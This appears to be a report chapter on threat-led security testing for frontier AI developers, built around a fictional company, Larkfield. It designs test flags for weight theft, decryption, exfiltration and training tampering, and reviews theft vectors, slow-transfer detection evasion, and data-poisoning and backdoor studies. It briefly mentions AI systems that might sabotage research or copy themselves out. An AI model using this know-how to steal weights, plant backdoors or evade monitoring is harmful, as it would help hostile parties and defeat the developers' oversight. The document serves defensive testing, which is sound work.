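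Developers' safety frameworks also concentrate on weights. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to prevent both exfiltration and unauthorised modification of weights, since either could let someone remove a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security side of the company's standard as preventing anyone from obtaining weights illicitly. Anthropic's 2026 policy also addresses modified weights, malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive, and sabotage by AI systems, and it includes plans for central logs of all critical development work.

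| Source | Weights | Tampering during development | Algorithmic secrets | Continued operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | Secrecy, integrity and availability of covered models | Poisoned or backdoored inputs | Research and software | Availability of all listed assets |
| Samwald and colleagues | Unreleased weights, until publication or secure deletion | Checks on training data; sabotage by models | No objective | No objective |
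| Google | Exfiltration and unauthorised modification | Training-data review suggested at its lowest recommended level | No recommended level | No recommended level |
| Anthropic | Theft and unauthorised modification | Logs and sabotage controls | A reason to redact public reports | No objective |

The clearest disagreement is over algorithmic secrets. The companies may still protect their research despite the gap in their frameworks, since both documents deal with catastrophic harm and Google notes that other considerations may lead it to apply stricter security. But Google expects AI to accelerate AI research more through systems of models built into workflows than through a model alone, and concludes that stolen weights would matter less. It uses this as one argument against recommending very costly security for weights at that stage. If the workflows hold so much of the value, they should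 be on the list of crown jewels, yet Google's framework recommends no security level for them.

The documents also differ on how much protection is enough. Google recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 across the industry once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research, but says it can't commit to this on its own. Thiergart and colleagues see a developer approaching fully automated research as the main use case for SL5. These levels affect which attackers a test should imitate, but they don't determine which functions to test.

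The Code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are publicly available, and Google may also accept weaker security for a model when comparable models are less secure. This makes sense for misuse, because a thief would gain little that was not already freely available. It makes less sense for tampering, because a company could serve an older, weaker model to millions of people, and an altered version could do a lot of harm even though nobody would bother to steal the original.

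The Code calls for frequent red teaming "as appropriate" to check network and physical access, and Google's framework suggests red-team exercises that simulate well-resourced adversaries. Neither explains how to choose the targets, so a developer following either one would still need a scoping method.

### Larkfield, an invented developer

Larkfield is a simple fictional company that serves as an example for the rest of the procedure. Its best model has 1 trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each, the weights take up 2 terabytes, which would fit on one portable drive.

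Larkfield keeps the weights at two storage sites and trains new models on one cluster. It serves customers and staff from its own machines and from two commercial clouds. Five places therefore hold a full copy of the finished model, not counting the checkpoints on the cluster. Outside evaluators test new models before release through a special interface and do not hold copies. Their access is still sensitive because, under the Code, evaluation teams should have adequate access to a model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

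The control team might put these five functions in scope:

| Function | Main supporting systems | Reason for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of model weights | Two storage sites; encryption keys; register of copies; weights on all serving machines; identity system | Theft is irreversible, could put dangerous abilities in hostile hands and need not interrupt any service |
| Training new models | Training cluster and its management plane; datasets; checkpoint storage; identity system | A halted run could waste months of work, and hidden tampering could reach every later product |
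| Serving models to customers and staff | Larkfield's serving machines; two cloud services; customer interface; release system; identity system | Outsiders depend on it, and an altered model could reach them all at once |
| Custody of algorithmic secrets | Code repositories; experiment records; internal documents; identity system | A rival could use them to build a comparable model without stealing any weights |
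| Safety evaluation and release decisions | Evaluators' interface; results database; approval records; identity system | False results could lead Larkfield to release a dangerous model |

A full scope specification document would also cover suppliers, countries and the functions that Larkfield left out. Larkfield might leave out billing, for example, because late invoices would not stop customers from getting answers.

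The table covers all four groups of assets in the SL5 draft. Covered models appear under custody, training and serving, inputs under training, and outputs under serving. Research and software have their own row. The table also includes safety evaluation, which does not obviously belong to any of the draft's groups, because the control team also asked what Larkfield does and how that could go wrong.

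The custody row deliberately overlaps with serving, and both include the weights on the serving machines. If those weights were listed only under serving, the team would worry mainly about outages and altered answers, and might treat the weights as just another file the machines need. Listing them under custody too makes somebody responsible for keeping those copies secret, including the ones in the two clouds. The identity system is in every row because an intruder who controlled it could probably reach all five functions.

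Another developer could reasonably draw this table differently. A company that earned nearly all its revenue from customers might split serving into several functions, while one that used its models mainly for research might combine serving with training. The five rows also give little indication of which losses would be worst. Larkfield's directors would probably prefer a day-long outage to the theft of their best model, and the scenarios should reflect that.

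### A scenario for each security property

For banks, the rule that scenarios must cover all three security properties helps correct for a definition of critical functions based on disruption. For a developer that has already listed custody as a critical function, the rule might seem to have the opposite effect. If Larkfield runs only the minimum of three scenarios, one of them must include an outage, which may be the loss it fears least.

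There is still a decent case for keeping it. Thiergart and colleagues note that states have strong incentives to obtain advanced AI or to stop their rivals from obtaining it. A state with the second aim could benefit from halting a training run, even if it stole nothing. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. A test of the training cluster could therefore show whether Larkfield's defenders would pause an expensive run to investigate an intruder or let the run continue. Larkfield would probably learn less from an outage scenario aimed at the customer interface.

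The confidentiality requirement has the bigger flaw, because a scenario targeting any confidential data would satisfy it. A developer could have testers steal customers' conversations, which would be a serious breach, without ever having them try to steal the weights. A version of the rule for AI developers should require at least one scenario to target the weights of the most capable model. It should also require an integrity scenario to target a model or its training, since testers could otherwise meet the integrity requirement by changing a billing record.

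One scenario can involve several kinds of loss, so a developer could combine theft of the weights with an attack on the serving machines. But if testers spend eleven of their twelve weeks reaching the weights, they may barely attempt the attack on the serving machines, and a report that listed the scenario under both kinds of loss would overstate what they had tried.

In the first of Larkfield's three scenarios, testers could try only to steal the weights. In the second, they could try to alter a finished model on its way from storage to the serving machines. In the third, they could try to gain the power to halt a training run, and look for research code on the way. These scenarios would cover four of the five functions and all three properties. They would leave safety evaluation untested, and Larkfield should record that openly, as a bank's attestation would.

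## Flags for stored model weights

Larkfield knows of five places where its best model's weights are stored, but the least protected copy might be somewhere else. A researcher could have copied the weights to another server in March and forgotten to delete them. The control team therefore has to find every copy before it writes any flags.

### Finding every copy

The training cluster saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, throughout the training run. When training ends, the company stores the final files and backs them up at a second site. Engineers often make a compressed version that takes less compute to run, and researchers take copies to fine-tune the model or study how it works. For each release, the company copies the files to the serving machines. These machines also hold decrypted weights in accelerator memory and need their own flags.

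RAND counts less secure copies as a separate attack route. These include deliberate copies, such as backups that the security team doesn't know about or hasn't protected well, and leftovers, such as old checkpoints or a copy that somebody meant to keep for a day. Its examples come from outside AI. Thieves stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop that held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers reached Uber's user data through database backups in a less secure environment. Better protection for the main database would not have prevented either breach.

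An inventory for Larkfield might start like this:

| Copy or route | Why it exists | What Larkfield might overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Final files at two storage sites | Master copy and backup | Looser access rules at the backup site |
| Checkpoints | Recovery from a failed training run | Old checkpoints that somebody moved to cheaper storage |
| Compressed versions | Cheaper serving and experiments | Smaller files that are easier to steal |
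| Research copies | Fine-tuning, debugging and study of the model | Temporary copies with no deletion date |
| Transfers between sites and to the clouds | Backup and release of new models | Partial files on intermediate servers |
| Encryption keys | Access to the stored files | Emergency accounts that can use every key |

For each copy, the team should also record its size, who can read it, which key unlocks it, how fast the system holding it can send data out, and when someone will delete it. A developer that already keeps the register required by the EU's Code of Practice would have done some of this work already.

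A register lists only the copies that people have reported. At SL2, RAND expects a company either to prevent copies that break its security rules or to search its network for them regularly. At SL3, the weights may be stored in only a few centrally managed places, no more than 20 people can copy them, and every full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Popular research tools for debugging and for studying a model's internals do not meet these rules, because they give full access to the weights. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how far to cut access. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of authorised people fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

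Strict rules could even make the register less accurate, because a researcher who has to wait a week for an approved copy has a reason to keep the last one. The control team should therefore compare the register with a search of the company's storage before the test. Developers usually split weights across many files, so the search should look for large folders as well as large files.

The finished inventory would be very useful to a thief. The testers should not get it, because a real attacker would have to find the copies without it. Finding a copy that the control team didn't list is an important result, even if that copy has no flag. For the listed copies, the team could name every store as a supporting system and let testers reach the flag at any of them. A flag on only the best-guarded store would mostly test whether the company had picked the right store to guard.

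### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND's 2024 catalogue of ways to steal weights is still the starting point for work on the subject. It has 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

| Category | Number of vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving an employee |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the software that checks permissions |
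| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Getting into a data centre |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a supplier that has access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or threatening an employee |

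The researchers drew on written sources and interviews with 32 experts. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. They then scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. Eight vectors were probably out of reach for everyone except the state-level groups. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but much less about physical attacks, supply chains and human spies. They mostly agreed that there was large uncertainty about the AI-specific vectors.

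A control team could use the catalogue to check whether its scenarios are too similar. If all three scenarios begin with a deceived employee, the team will learn little about the other eight categories. But the catalogue would make a poor test plan. Three scenarios can try only a fraction of the 38 vectors, and a sensible test would exclude at least one of them, a military takeover of the data centre.

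Thiergart and colleagues have since extended this work beyond theft to tampering, outages and AI systems that might sabotage research or copy themselves out, although their draft does not yet include defences specific to such systems. They also describe "composition attacks", in which an intruder gets data out by combining several operations that the system individually allows. This matters for flags because a theft may appear in the logs as a series of permitted steps.

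Anthropic's May 2025 security report groups the threats to weights into six vectors, ordered by stage. The first four are ways to gain access: employees' devices, suppliers, physical attacks and cloud systems. The fifth is privilege escalation and the sixth is exfiltration. RAND's nine categories are mostly about gaining access, and none is specifically about moving a very large file out over a network. Moving such a file presents difficulties that stealing a password does not, so exfiltration deserves its own flag.

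### Three graded flags

No published standard sets flags for model weights. The three flags below follow the pattern of the bank flags, and reaching each one brings testers closer to a completed theft.

| Flag | Property threatened | Proof of capture | False success to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read access to a weight store | Confidentiality | Testers return a secret code from a stand-in file with the same permissions as the weights | Testers see only file names or encrypted data, or can only query the model |
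| Use of a decryption key | Confidentiality | Testers return a phrase that the control team encrypted under the same key rules as the weights | Testers have administrator rights but have decrypted nothing |
| Sustained outbound transfer | Confidentiality | A stand-in file of realistic size arrives outside the company, complete and unaltered | The file shrank on the way, stayed on company systems, or used a route opened for the test |

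A stand-in file is a harmless marked object that testers capture in place of the real weights. For the read-access flag, the control team can use a small file containing a random code, which testers can learn only by reading the file. The team puts it beside the real files and gives it identical permissions. An account that can also change the files would threaten the model's integrity, but tampering is easier to test on checkpoints in the training cluster.

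Testers who gain use of a model may wrongly count this as access to its weights. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, describes a case from April 2026 in which contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an Anthropic API key. The key gave them access to models including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but they never reached any weights. In a threat-led test, the same intrusion would be a serious finding about access to the model, but it would not count as capturing the read-access flag.

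Read access to the stored weights may yield only encrypted data, so the decryption key needs its own flag. At SL2, RAND expects companies to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a key management system. Such a system can decrypt data on request without releasing the key, so the flag should require testers to use the key, not obtain a copy of it. The test should establish whether an administrator of the system can decrypt the weights alone or needs a colleague's approval.

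The control team should look closely at emergency access. RAND's interviewees said that even in systems with several layers of defence, a few people in operations or the legal department may have "break glass" access, in some cases to every relevant encryption key. Some of these people are not very technical, which makes them easier to deceive. At SL5, RAND would remove all alternative ways to recover a key. Attackers would then have one less tempting target, but if the company lost a key, it would also lose the data encrypted with it.

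Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping certain keys in a secure part of the accelerator that the host computer cannot access. If Larkfield did this, testers who took complete control of the host should still fail to capture the key flag. If they captured it, Larkfield would know that something in the accelerator had not worked as intended.

The transfer flag has some precedent. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes software that runs beside the weights and continually tries to reach an outside address, and a team that starts from the secure server and looks for ways out. The control that Thiergart and colleagues adopt from a US government security catalogue also requires exfiltration tests, at a frequency the organisation chooses. Both approaches test exfiltration on its own, whereas a threat-led test can show whether an attacker who got in from outside could also get the weights out.

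The three results together demonstrate a theft only if they involve the same copy of the weights. If testers read an encrypted backup, used a key that unlocks only research copies, and sent a stand-in file from a third system, they would capture three flags without showing that anyone could steal a usable model. The report should state which copy each flag belonged to and whether the testers needed a leg-up from the control team to reach it.

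### Why testers should leave the real weights alone

Letting testers take the actual model would be a bad idea. Their server would hold another copy, quite possibly a less secure one, and the developer could not reliably confirm that they had deleted everything. A security firm that tested several developers this way would become one of the best targets in the industry. The exercise would also break the policy it was supposed to check, since RAND's SL3 benchmark allows no third-party service access to the weights. And the developer would learn very little extra, because a network carries 2 terabytes of random numbers in the same way as 2 terabytes of weights.

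The control team should fill the stand-in with random data, because a file full of zeros would compress to almost nothing and cross the network in moments. The stand-in should have the same format, folder structure and encryption as a real model. If the company's monitoring recognises weight files by their names or contents, the team should register the stand-in as an ordinary new version. Otherwise the testers might get it past a system that would have caught real weights.

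The opposite mistake is to use a stand-in that sets off an alarm the real weights would not, which would make the defenders look better than they are. RAND suggests placing a fake copy of the weights where no employee has a reason to touch it, so that any access sets off an alarm. Many experts doubt that such decoys work, but a company may use them anyway. If the testers access one of the company's existing decoys and set off an alarm, the defenders deserve the credit.

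Testers who reach the stand-in can often read the real files beside it. They should agree beforehand not to open or copy the real files, and the control team should check the access logs afterwards to confirm they didn't.

### How long the transfer takes

The size of the weights gives a developer an unusual advantage. A password leaves the building instantly, while a large model can take months if the connection is slow enough. The calculation is simple:

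time in seconds = size in bits ÷ rate in bits per second

Larkfield stores each of its model's weights in 16 bits, and the full file takes up 2 terabytes. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits per weight, because models compressed this way still perform decently. That would reduce the file to 500 gigabytes and cut every transfer time to a quarter.

| Outbound rate | Full weights, 2 terabytes | 4-bit version, 500 gigabytes |
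|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

Defenders would have months to notice the full transfer at the lowest rate, but at the highest rate the theft could be over before anyone had read the alert.

The same formula gives the rate needed to send the weights in a given time. Testers would need about 2.2 megabits per second from the first day to send the full weights in twelve weeks, the minimum length of the attack in an EU test. A thief with two years would need only about 0.25 megabits per second. For the 4-bit version, these rates fall to about 0.55 and 0.06 megabits per second.

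Testers will not start sending on the first day. Suppose they reached the stand-in with three weeks left and found that they could send 1 megabit per second without anyone noticing. By the end, they would have moved 227 gigabytes, or about 11 percent of a 2-terabyte file, and the report would list the flag as uncaptured. But a thief who found the same opening could steal the full weights in 185 days, or the 4-bit version in 46.

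Even the incomplete transfer might do harm. Many models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only some parts of the network process each token. RAND warns that stealing a portion of such a model, perhaps a quarter, might give the thief dangerous capabilities. A quarter of Larkfield's 4-bit version is 125 gigabytes, which would take less than twelve days to transfer at 1 megabit per second. RAND therefore recommends that developers treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than the stored file when setting their limits.

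For a better transfer flag, testers would record the transfer rate, how long they sustained it and whether anyone responded, and calculate how long a full theft would take. To get a useful result in the time available, the control team could set a threshold beforehand, such as ten days of undetected transfer at a rate that would remove the 4-bit version within two years. The team could use a 500-gigabyte stand-in, but the report should then mention that a thief would first have to compress the weights inside the company, which would give the company another chance to catch them.

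The extrapolation has a weakness. Going unnoticed for three weeks doesn't prove that a thief could stay hidden for six months, because a longer theft gives the defenders more chances to notice it. If they had a 1 percent chance of noticing the transfer on any given day, testers would get through three weeks unnoticed about 81 percent of the time. A thief would go unnoticed for the 46 days needed to take the 4-bit version 63 percent of the time, and for the 185 days needed to take the full weights only 16 percent of the time.

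But the daily chance of detection may change over time. Software that looks for unusual traffic may come to treat a slow, steady transfer as normal, so the thief would be most likely to be caught in the first few days. But an annual review of network traffic might catch a transfer that the software had missed for months. The test can measure the rate fairly well, but the chance that the theft goes undetected for two years remains partly a guess.

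### Limits on what can leave

A developer can use this arithmetic by limiting how much data leaves the systems that hold the weights. RAND's benchmarks set such limits at three security levels. At SL3, researchers can run their own code on the weights in an environment that releases, for instance, less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. At SL4, hardware limits all network connections out of the protected area to a combined total of perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year. SL5 keeps that limit and adds a cap of 50 gigabytes per month on everything that leaves a completely isolated network, including material that people carry out.

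For Larkfield, 5 percent of the stored 2 terabytes is 100 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to remove the full weights but only five to remove the 4-bit version. If the company followed RAND's advice and based its limit on the 4-bit size, removing that version would also take 20 years. The ceiling of 50 gigabytes per month is weaker, because a thief who could use all of it would remove the 4-bit version in ten months. At SL5, however, several people must review and approve anything that leaves, so the thief would have to deceive them repeatedly.

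Individual download limits can also add up to a large total. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each receive a quota of 1 gigabyte per month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than 40 years to take Larkfield's 4-bit version, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months. A test should therefore check whether anyone monitors total downloads across accounts.

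RAND reports a "heated debate" among experts over whether these limits are worthwhile. Some call them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others call them ineffective and very disruptive. They may disagree partly because companies use their models differently. A research team that needs only a few charts and test scores could work within a tight limit, but a service that sends answers to millions of customers has to let far more data out.

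Thiergart and colleagues build their draft standard around the tighter case. Their weight enclaves sit inside a larger network with no outside connections, and only signed code can run in them. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so the limit should hold even if the defenders never notice the theft. The draft sets no single figure because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the attackers the company has in mind. It assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and calls for other controls if it is not. To save bandwidth, a company could combine results inside the enclave or remove the model's working notes from its answers.

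This design would not cover all of Larkfield's copies. The isolated network has no publicly accessible systems, so the models Larkfield serves to customers would have to stay outside it. Moving weights between enclaves is also difficult. At the limit of 1 megabit per second, sending a finished model to a second site would take half a year. The draft requires encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for that limit. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training across several sites infeasible.

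A courier who delivers a 2-terabyte drive in a day moves data at an average of 185 megabits per second, far above any limit discussed here. If Larkfield shipped weights this way, its inventory should include the drives, and a control team could set a read-access flag on a stand-in drive in transit. Taking the drive alone should not count as capturing the flag, because a thief without the key would have only encrypted data.

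### What Anthropic has published

In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary" controls to limit the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights, and called them more experimental than its other measures. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, which suggests they weren't that low yet. Anthropic benefited immediately from having to work out where its data was going before it could restrict the flow.

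Anthropic explained in its announcement that its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. This relies more on detection than the hardware cap in the SL5 draft does, so the two need different tests. Testers can measure a hard cap in an afternoon by sending data as fast as the connection allows. To test detection, they have to start slowly and raise the rate until somebody reacts. A company with both defences should ask for the slow transfer first, because the fast one will probably expose the testers.

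The same 2025 report describes two-party control, under which an employee who wants access to weights needs a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. In February 2026, Anthropic listed two-party control and the outbound limits among ten notable controls. The others include blocking unapproved software on employees' devices, making privileged users of its cloud systems log in again every hour, and preventing anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. Anthropic described the outbound limits as making the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, not as preventing it.

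According to rud.is, the August 2026 report again lists ten controls but redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which. The report also says Anthropic expects protecting the weights to get harder, because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies and because attackers are improving faster than defences. Anthropic also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as developers close off other ways to extract a model's abilities.

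The 2025 report said that Anthropic might eventually have to move its weights to networks with no outside connections, and described the outbound limits as a step in that direction. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under "extreme security practices" and had examined which systems would take longest to change. A prototype does not protect the weights in daily use, but it could show which routine tasks would stop working and therefore where staff would later want exceptions.

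Neither the 2025 report nor the February list gives the actual outbound rate, so outsiders cannot put Anthropic's figure into the formula. Anthropic has a fair reason to be vague, as it says it redacts its public safety roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. A threat-led test could fill some of this gap in private. Testers with one stolen account should be unable to read the stand-in file if two-party control works as described, and unable to copy it to their own cloud account if the storage restrictions work. The testers might also find an undisclosed exception to a control, and the developer's board could then decide whether to keep it.

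## Flags for training clusters

An intruder in the training cluster could tamper with Larkfield's next model or stop the company from finishing it, and the flags for training cover these two risks. An intruder could also copy the checkpoints stored there, but those need the same flags as any other stored weights.

### From raw data to release

Larkfield trains a model in two broad steps. Pretraining, the long and expensive one, teaches the model to predict text from a huge dataset. Post-training then uses smaller, mostly private datasets to turn the result into a useful assistant. Both steps follow much the same path:

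| Stage | What tampering threatens | What a stoppage threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Data intake | The model learns from an attacker's examples | Delay, or loss of data that is expensive to collect again |
| Code and configuration | Bad settings or altered code weaken the whole run | The run cannot start or resume |
| Job scheduling | A job runs with the wrong code or data | The run halts midway |
| Accelerators and network | Wrong calculations feed into the weights | An expensive cluster sits idle |
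| Checkpoints | A resumed run continues from an altered model | The run has nothing to restart from |
| Evaluation | False results hide a fault or a dangerous ability | Managers feel pressure to release without full results |
| Approval for release | Customers receive a model that nobody approved | A fix for a faulty model arrives late |

A control team could match these stages to the four data-centre zones in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft written for NIST, the American standards agency. The computing zone holds the accelerators, and the storage zone holds the datasets and checkpoints. Outside data arrives through the access zone. The management zone runs the job scheduler, the identity system and the monitoring, so an intruder there could affect almost every stage in the table.

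Training clusters often break down without being attacked. Guo and Tomlinson say that their hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. Some systems can restart from a checkpoint or recompute only the part of a step that a fault destroyed. Chips can also return wrong answers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Many defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests.

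An engineer who sees a halted job or a strange result can readily find an innocent explanation, which will usually be right, and this gives a saboteur good cover. A test should therefore record whether anyone considered a deliberate cause, as well as how quickly the job restarted.

Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls hardware, among the most significant threats. Each server has a management processor that lets administrators restart or reconfigure the server remotely. This processor works below the operating system, so an intruder who has used it to alter the firmware may still have access after administrators reinstall the operating system.

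### What the standards leave out

The NIST draft is a first step towards a standard, and its comment period closed on 25 September 2026. Guo and Tomlinson say that AI data centres lack established standards and best practices. They cover only the computing environment and leave buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to related work.

Most of the recommendations are fairly basic: strong monitoring, continuous checks on every user and device, and human approval before a model goes into production. The recommendation to keep custody records for data, from its arrival to its influence on the weights, is much harder for operators to follow. A company can log which files it used, but *AI Integrity* counts tracing a particular behaviour back to particular files among methods that remain significantly underdeveloped.

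Private companies are free to ignore the draft, but the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications have ended up in federal contracts and that this one could too.

The February 2026 gap analysis of security standards by the Foundation for American Innovation covers a data centre used to train frontier models, with one owner and one tenant, a narrower case that fits Larkfield's cluster well. Much of conventional security consists of monitoring traffic that enters and leaves a building. In a training cluster, the heaviest traffic runs between machines inside the building, at volumes that may make inspection infeasible. Unlike an office network, the accelerator network also has no points where a defender could inspect or block traffic.

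If testers move through Larkfield's accelerator network unnoticed, the security staff may have ignored an alarm, or the network may have no sensor to raise one. Retraining the staff would fix only the first problem.

The think tank also finds that existing standards do too little to protect checkpoint integrity, and that the industry has no common vocabulary for incidents such as checkpoint manipulation. It recommends extending NIST's controls for high-impact systems until a dedicated standard exists. Operators should treat the management plane as their most sensitive network and prepare response plans for poisoned checkpoints and sabotaged runs. Those plans should allow for a slow recovery and for the possibility that the intruder may have been inside for a long time.

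### Sabotage and subversion

*AI Integrity* separates two aims that an attacker might have. Model sabotage degrades a model, for example by making it less capable or more expensive to run. Model subversion plants behaviour that serves the attacker, and it comes in three degrees:

- a systematic bias, such as favouring one government's views
- a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger
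- a secret loyalty, with which the model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations without needing a trigger

*AI Integrity* puts secret loyalties beyond current models but considers them plausible in the near future. Backdoors are already feasible.

Crude sabotage is easier to catch. Developers track a model's prediction error throughout training, so adding random noise to the weights would cause a noticeable jump from earlier checkpoints. Ordinary capability tests would also reveal a badly damaged model. A 2 percent loss of capability would be much harder to spot, because Larkfield would have no untouched version of the model for comparison. Capability tests are also little help against a backdoor, since the model behaves normally until it meets the trigger.

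The two aims can also require different access. Anyone can publish text on the web and hope that a developer collects it for pretraining. Most post-training data is private, so an attacker usually needs an insider or a stolen account to change it. That access also lets the attacker study the company's filters and write examples that get past them. *AI Integrity* suggests that developers may also vet post-training data less carefully because they worry more about the public web.

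Attackers could also swap a finished model for one they had poisoned elsewhere, or plant bugs that slow down training. *AI Integrity* leaves those bugs out of its analysis but calls them quite plausible. A threat-led test can easily include them, because the tester's objective is the same whether the altered code would weaken the model or slow its training.

### How much poison a model needs

Data poisoning means adding material to a training dataset so that the model learns something the developer did not intend. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which is a lot of text for a large model.

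In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so a poisoned model would produce gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

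One hundred documents were too few to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. If an attacker had needed to supply 0.1 percent of that data, it would have taken about 260 million tokens, some 600 times as many.

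The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when the team taught an existing model to switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data so that models would comply with harmful requests.

The pretraining experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters and planted simple behaviours, so the common summary that "250 documents can poison any model" overstates the result. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch. They also inserted the documents directly into the datasets. In its own account of the study, Anthropic argued that getting material into a developer's dataset is the main obstacle for attackers, more than the number of documents they need.

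A later experiment found that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive clean post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The trigger was meant to make an agent try to run a command chosen by the attacker. With the more effective kind of trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1 percent. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on capability tests.

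That result is worrying, but it took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1 percent of the training data), far more than 250. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the less effective kind of trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can plant a dangerous backdoor that survives post-training in a frontier model.

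It is also unclear whether size makes a model more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept their backdoors better, but all their models were trained on the same amount of data, so the larger ones had no extra clean text to dilute the poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse for a different kind of poison, which made models favour one company over a rival. After post-training, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, retained about 40 percent of the effect, while one with 709 million retained less than 15 percent. One plausible reason for the difference between the studies is that ordinary post-training gradually corrects a general preference but rarely changes behaviour that depends on an unusual trigger.

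### Screening training data

Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training dataset. They simulated comments on public web pages, without posting anything, and followed them through a typical data pipeline. About 3.4 percent of pages had comment sections. Software that extracts the main text kept 72 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those survived the later filters. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13 percent of targeted pages would carry a planted comment into the dataset. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages there would have to target roughly 190,000, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

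The filters in that pipeline remove low-quality text. They offer some incidental protection against poison because they discard so much text. Genuine comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2 percent.

A filter that looked for poison would need to be extraordinarily accurate. *AI Integrity* makes the point with a simple calculation:

poison an attacker must supply = poison the model must receive ÷ share the filter misses

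If 420,000 tokens are enough to poison a model and a filter catches 99.9 percent of poison, the attacker would have to supply 420 million tokens, which is only 0.00042 percent of a dataset of 100 trillion. This calculation assumes that the 2025 result holds for much larger models and that the filter's misses are random. An attacker who found a style of writing that the filter never catches would need no extra poison. Developers can't simply make the filter stricter, because it would then discard good data and weaken the model.

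Filters may not catch all poisoned training data. *AI Integrity* describes an attack on post-training data in which an AI judge, told exactly how the attack worked, still failed to remove the poisoned samples. Thiergart and colleagues call robust detection an open research problem. Their SL5 draft nevertheless requires developers to hold outside data in a separate staging area until it has passed automated checks and human review.

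The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) concludes that existing practices such as access control, monitoring and encryption could reduce many other risks to training data, but that filtering out poison does not fit those practices well. Threat-led testers are good at getting past access controls, so Larkfield should have them target the dataset after it has been screened. Larkfield can check the filters separately, as *AI Integrity* recommends, by planting samples that the filters ought to catch. If it uses an isolated copy of the pipeline, any samples the filters miss won't reach a training run.

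### Four flags

The flags below apply the bank format to the training path by analogy. The first three threaten integrity and the last threatens availability.

| Flag | Proof of capture | False success to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Change signed training code | The cluster accepts a package containing a harmless line, and a dummy job writes that line's random code to its log | Testers edit a draft that no job would use |
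| Add inert markers to a training dataset | The markers appear in the approved version that a run would read | The markers reach only a staging area or an abandoned copy |
| Alter a stand-in checkpoint | The normal loading process accepts the altered file as authentic and reports the changed value | Testers change the file but the loading process rejects it |
| Gain enough control of the scheduler to halt a run | Testers stop a dummy job with the same owner and protections as the real run | Testers can see the queue or stop only their own jobs |

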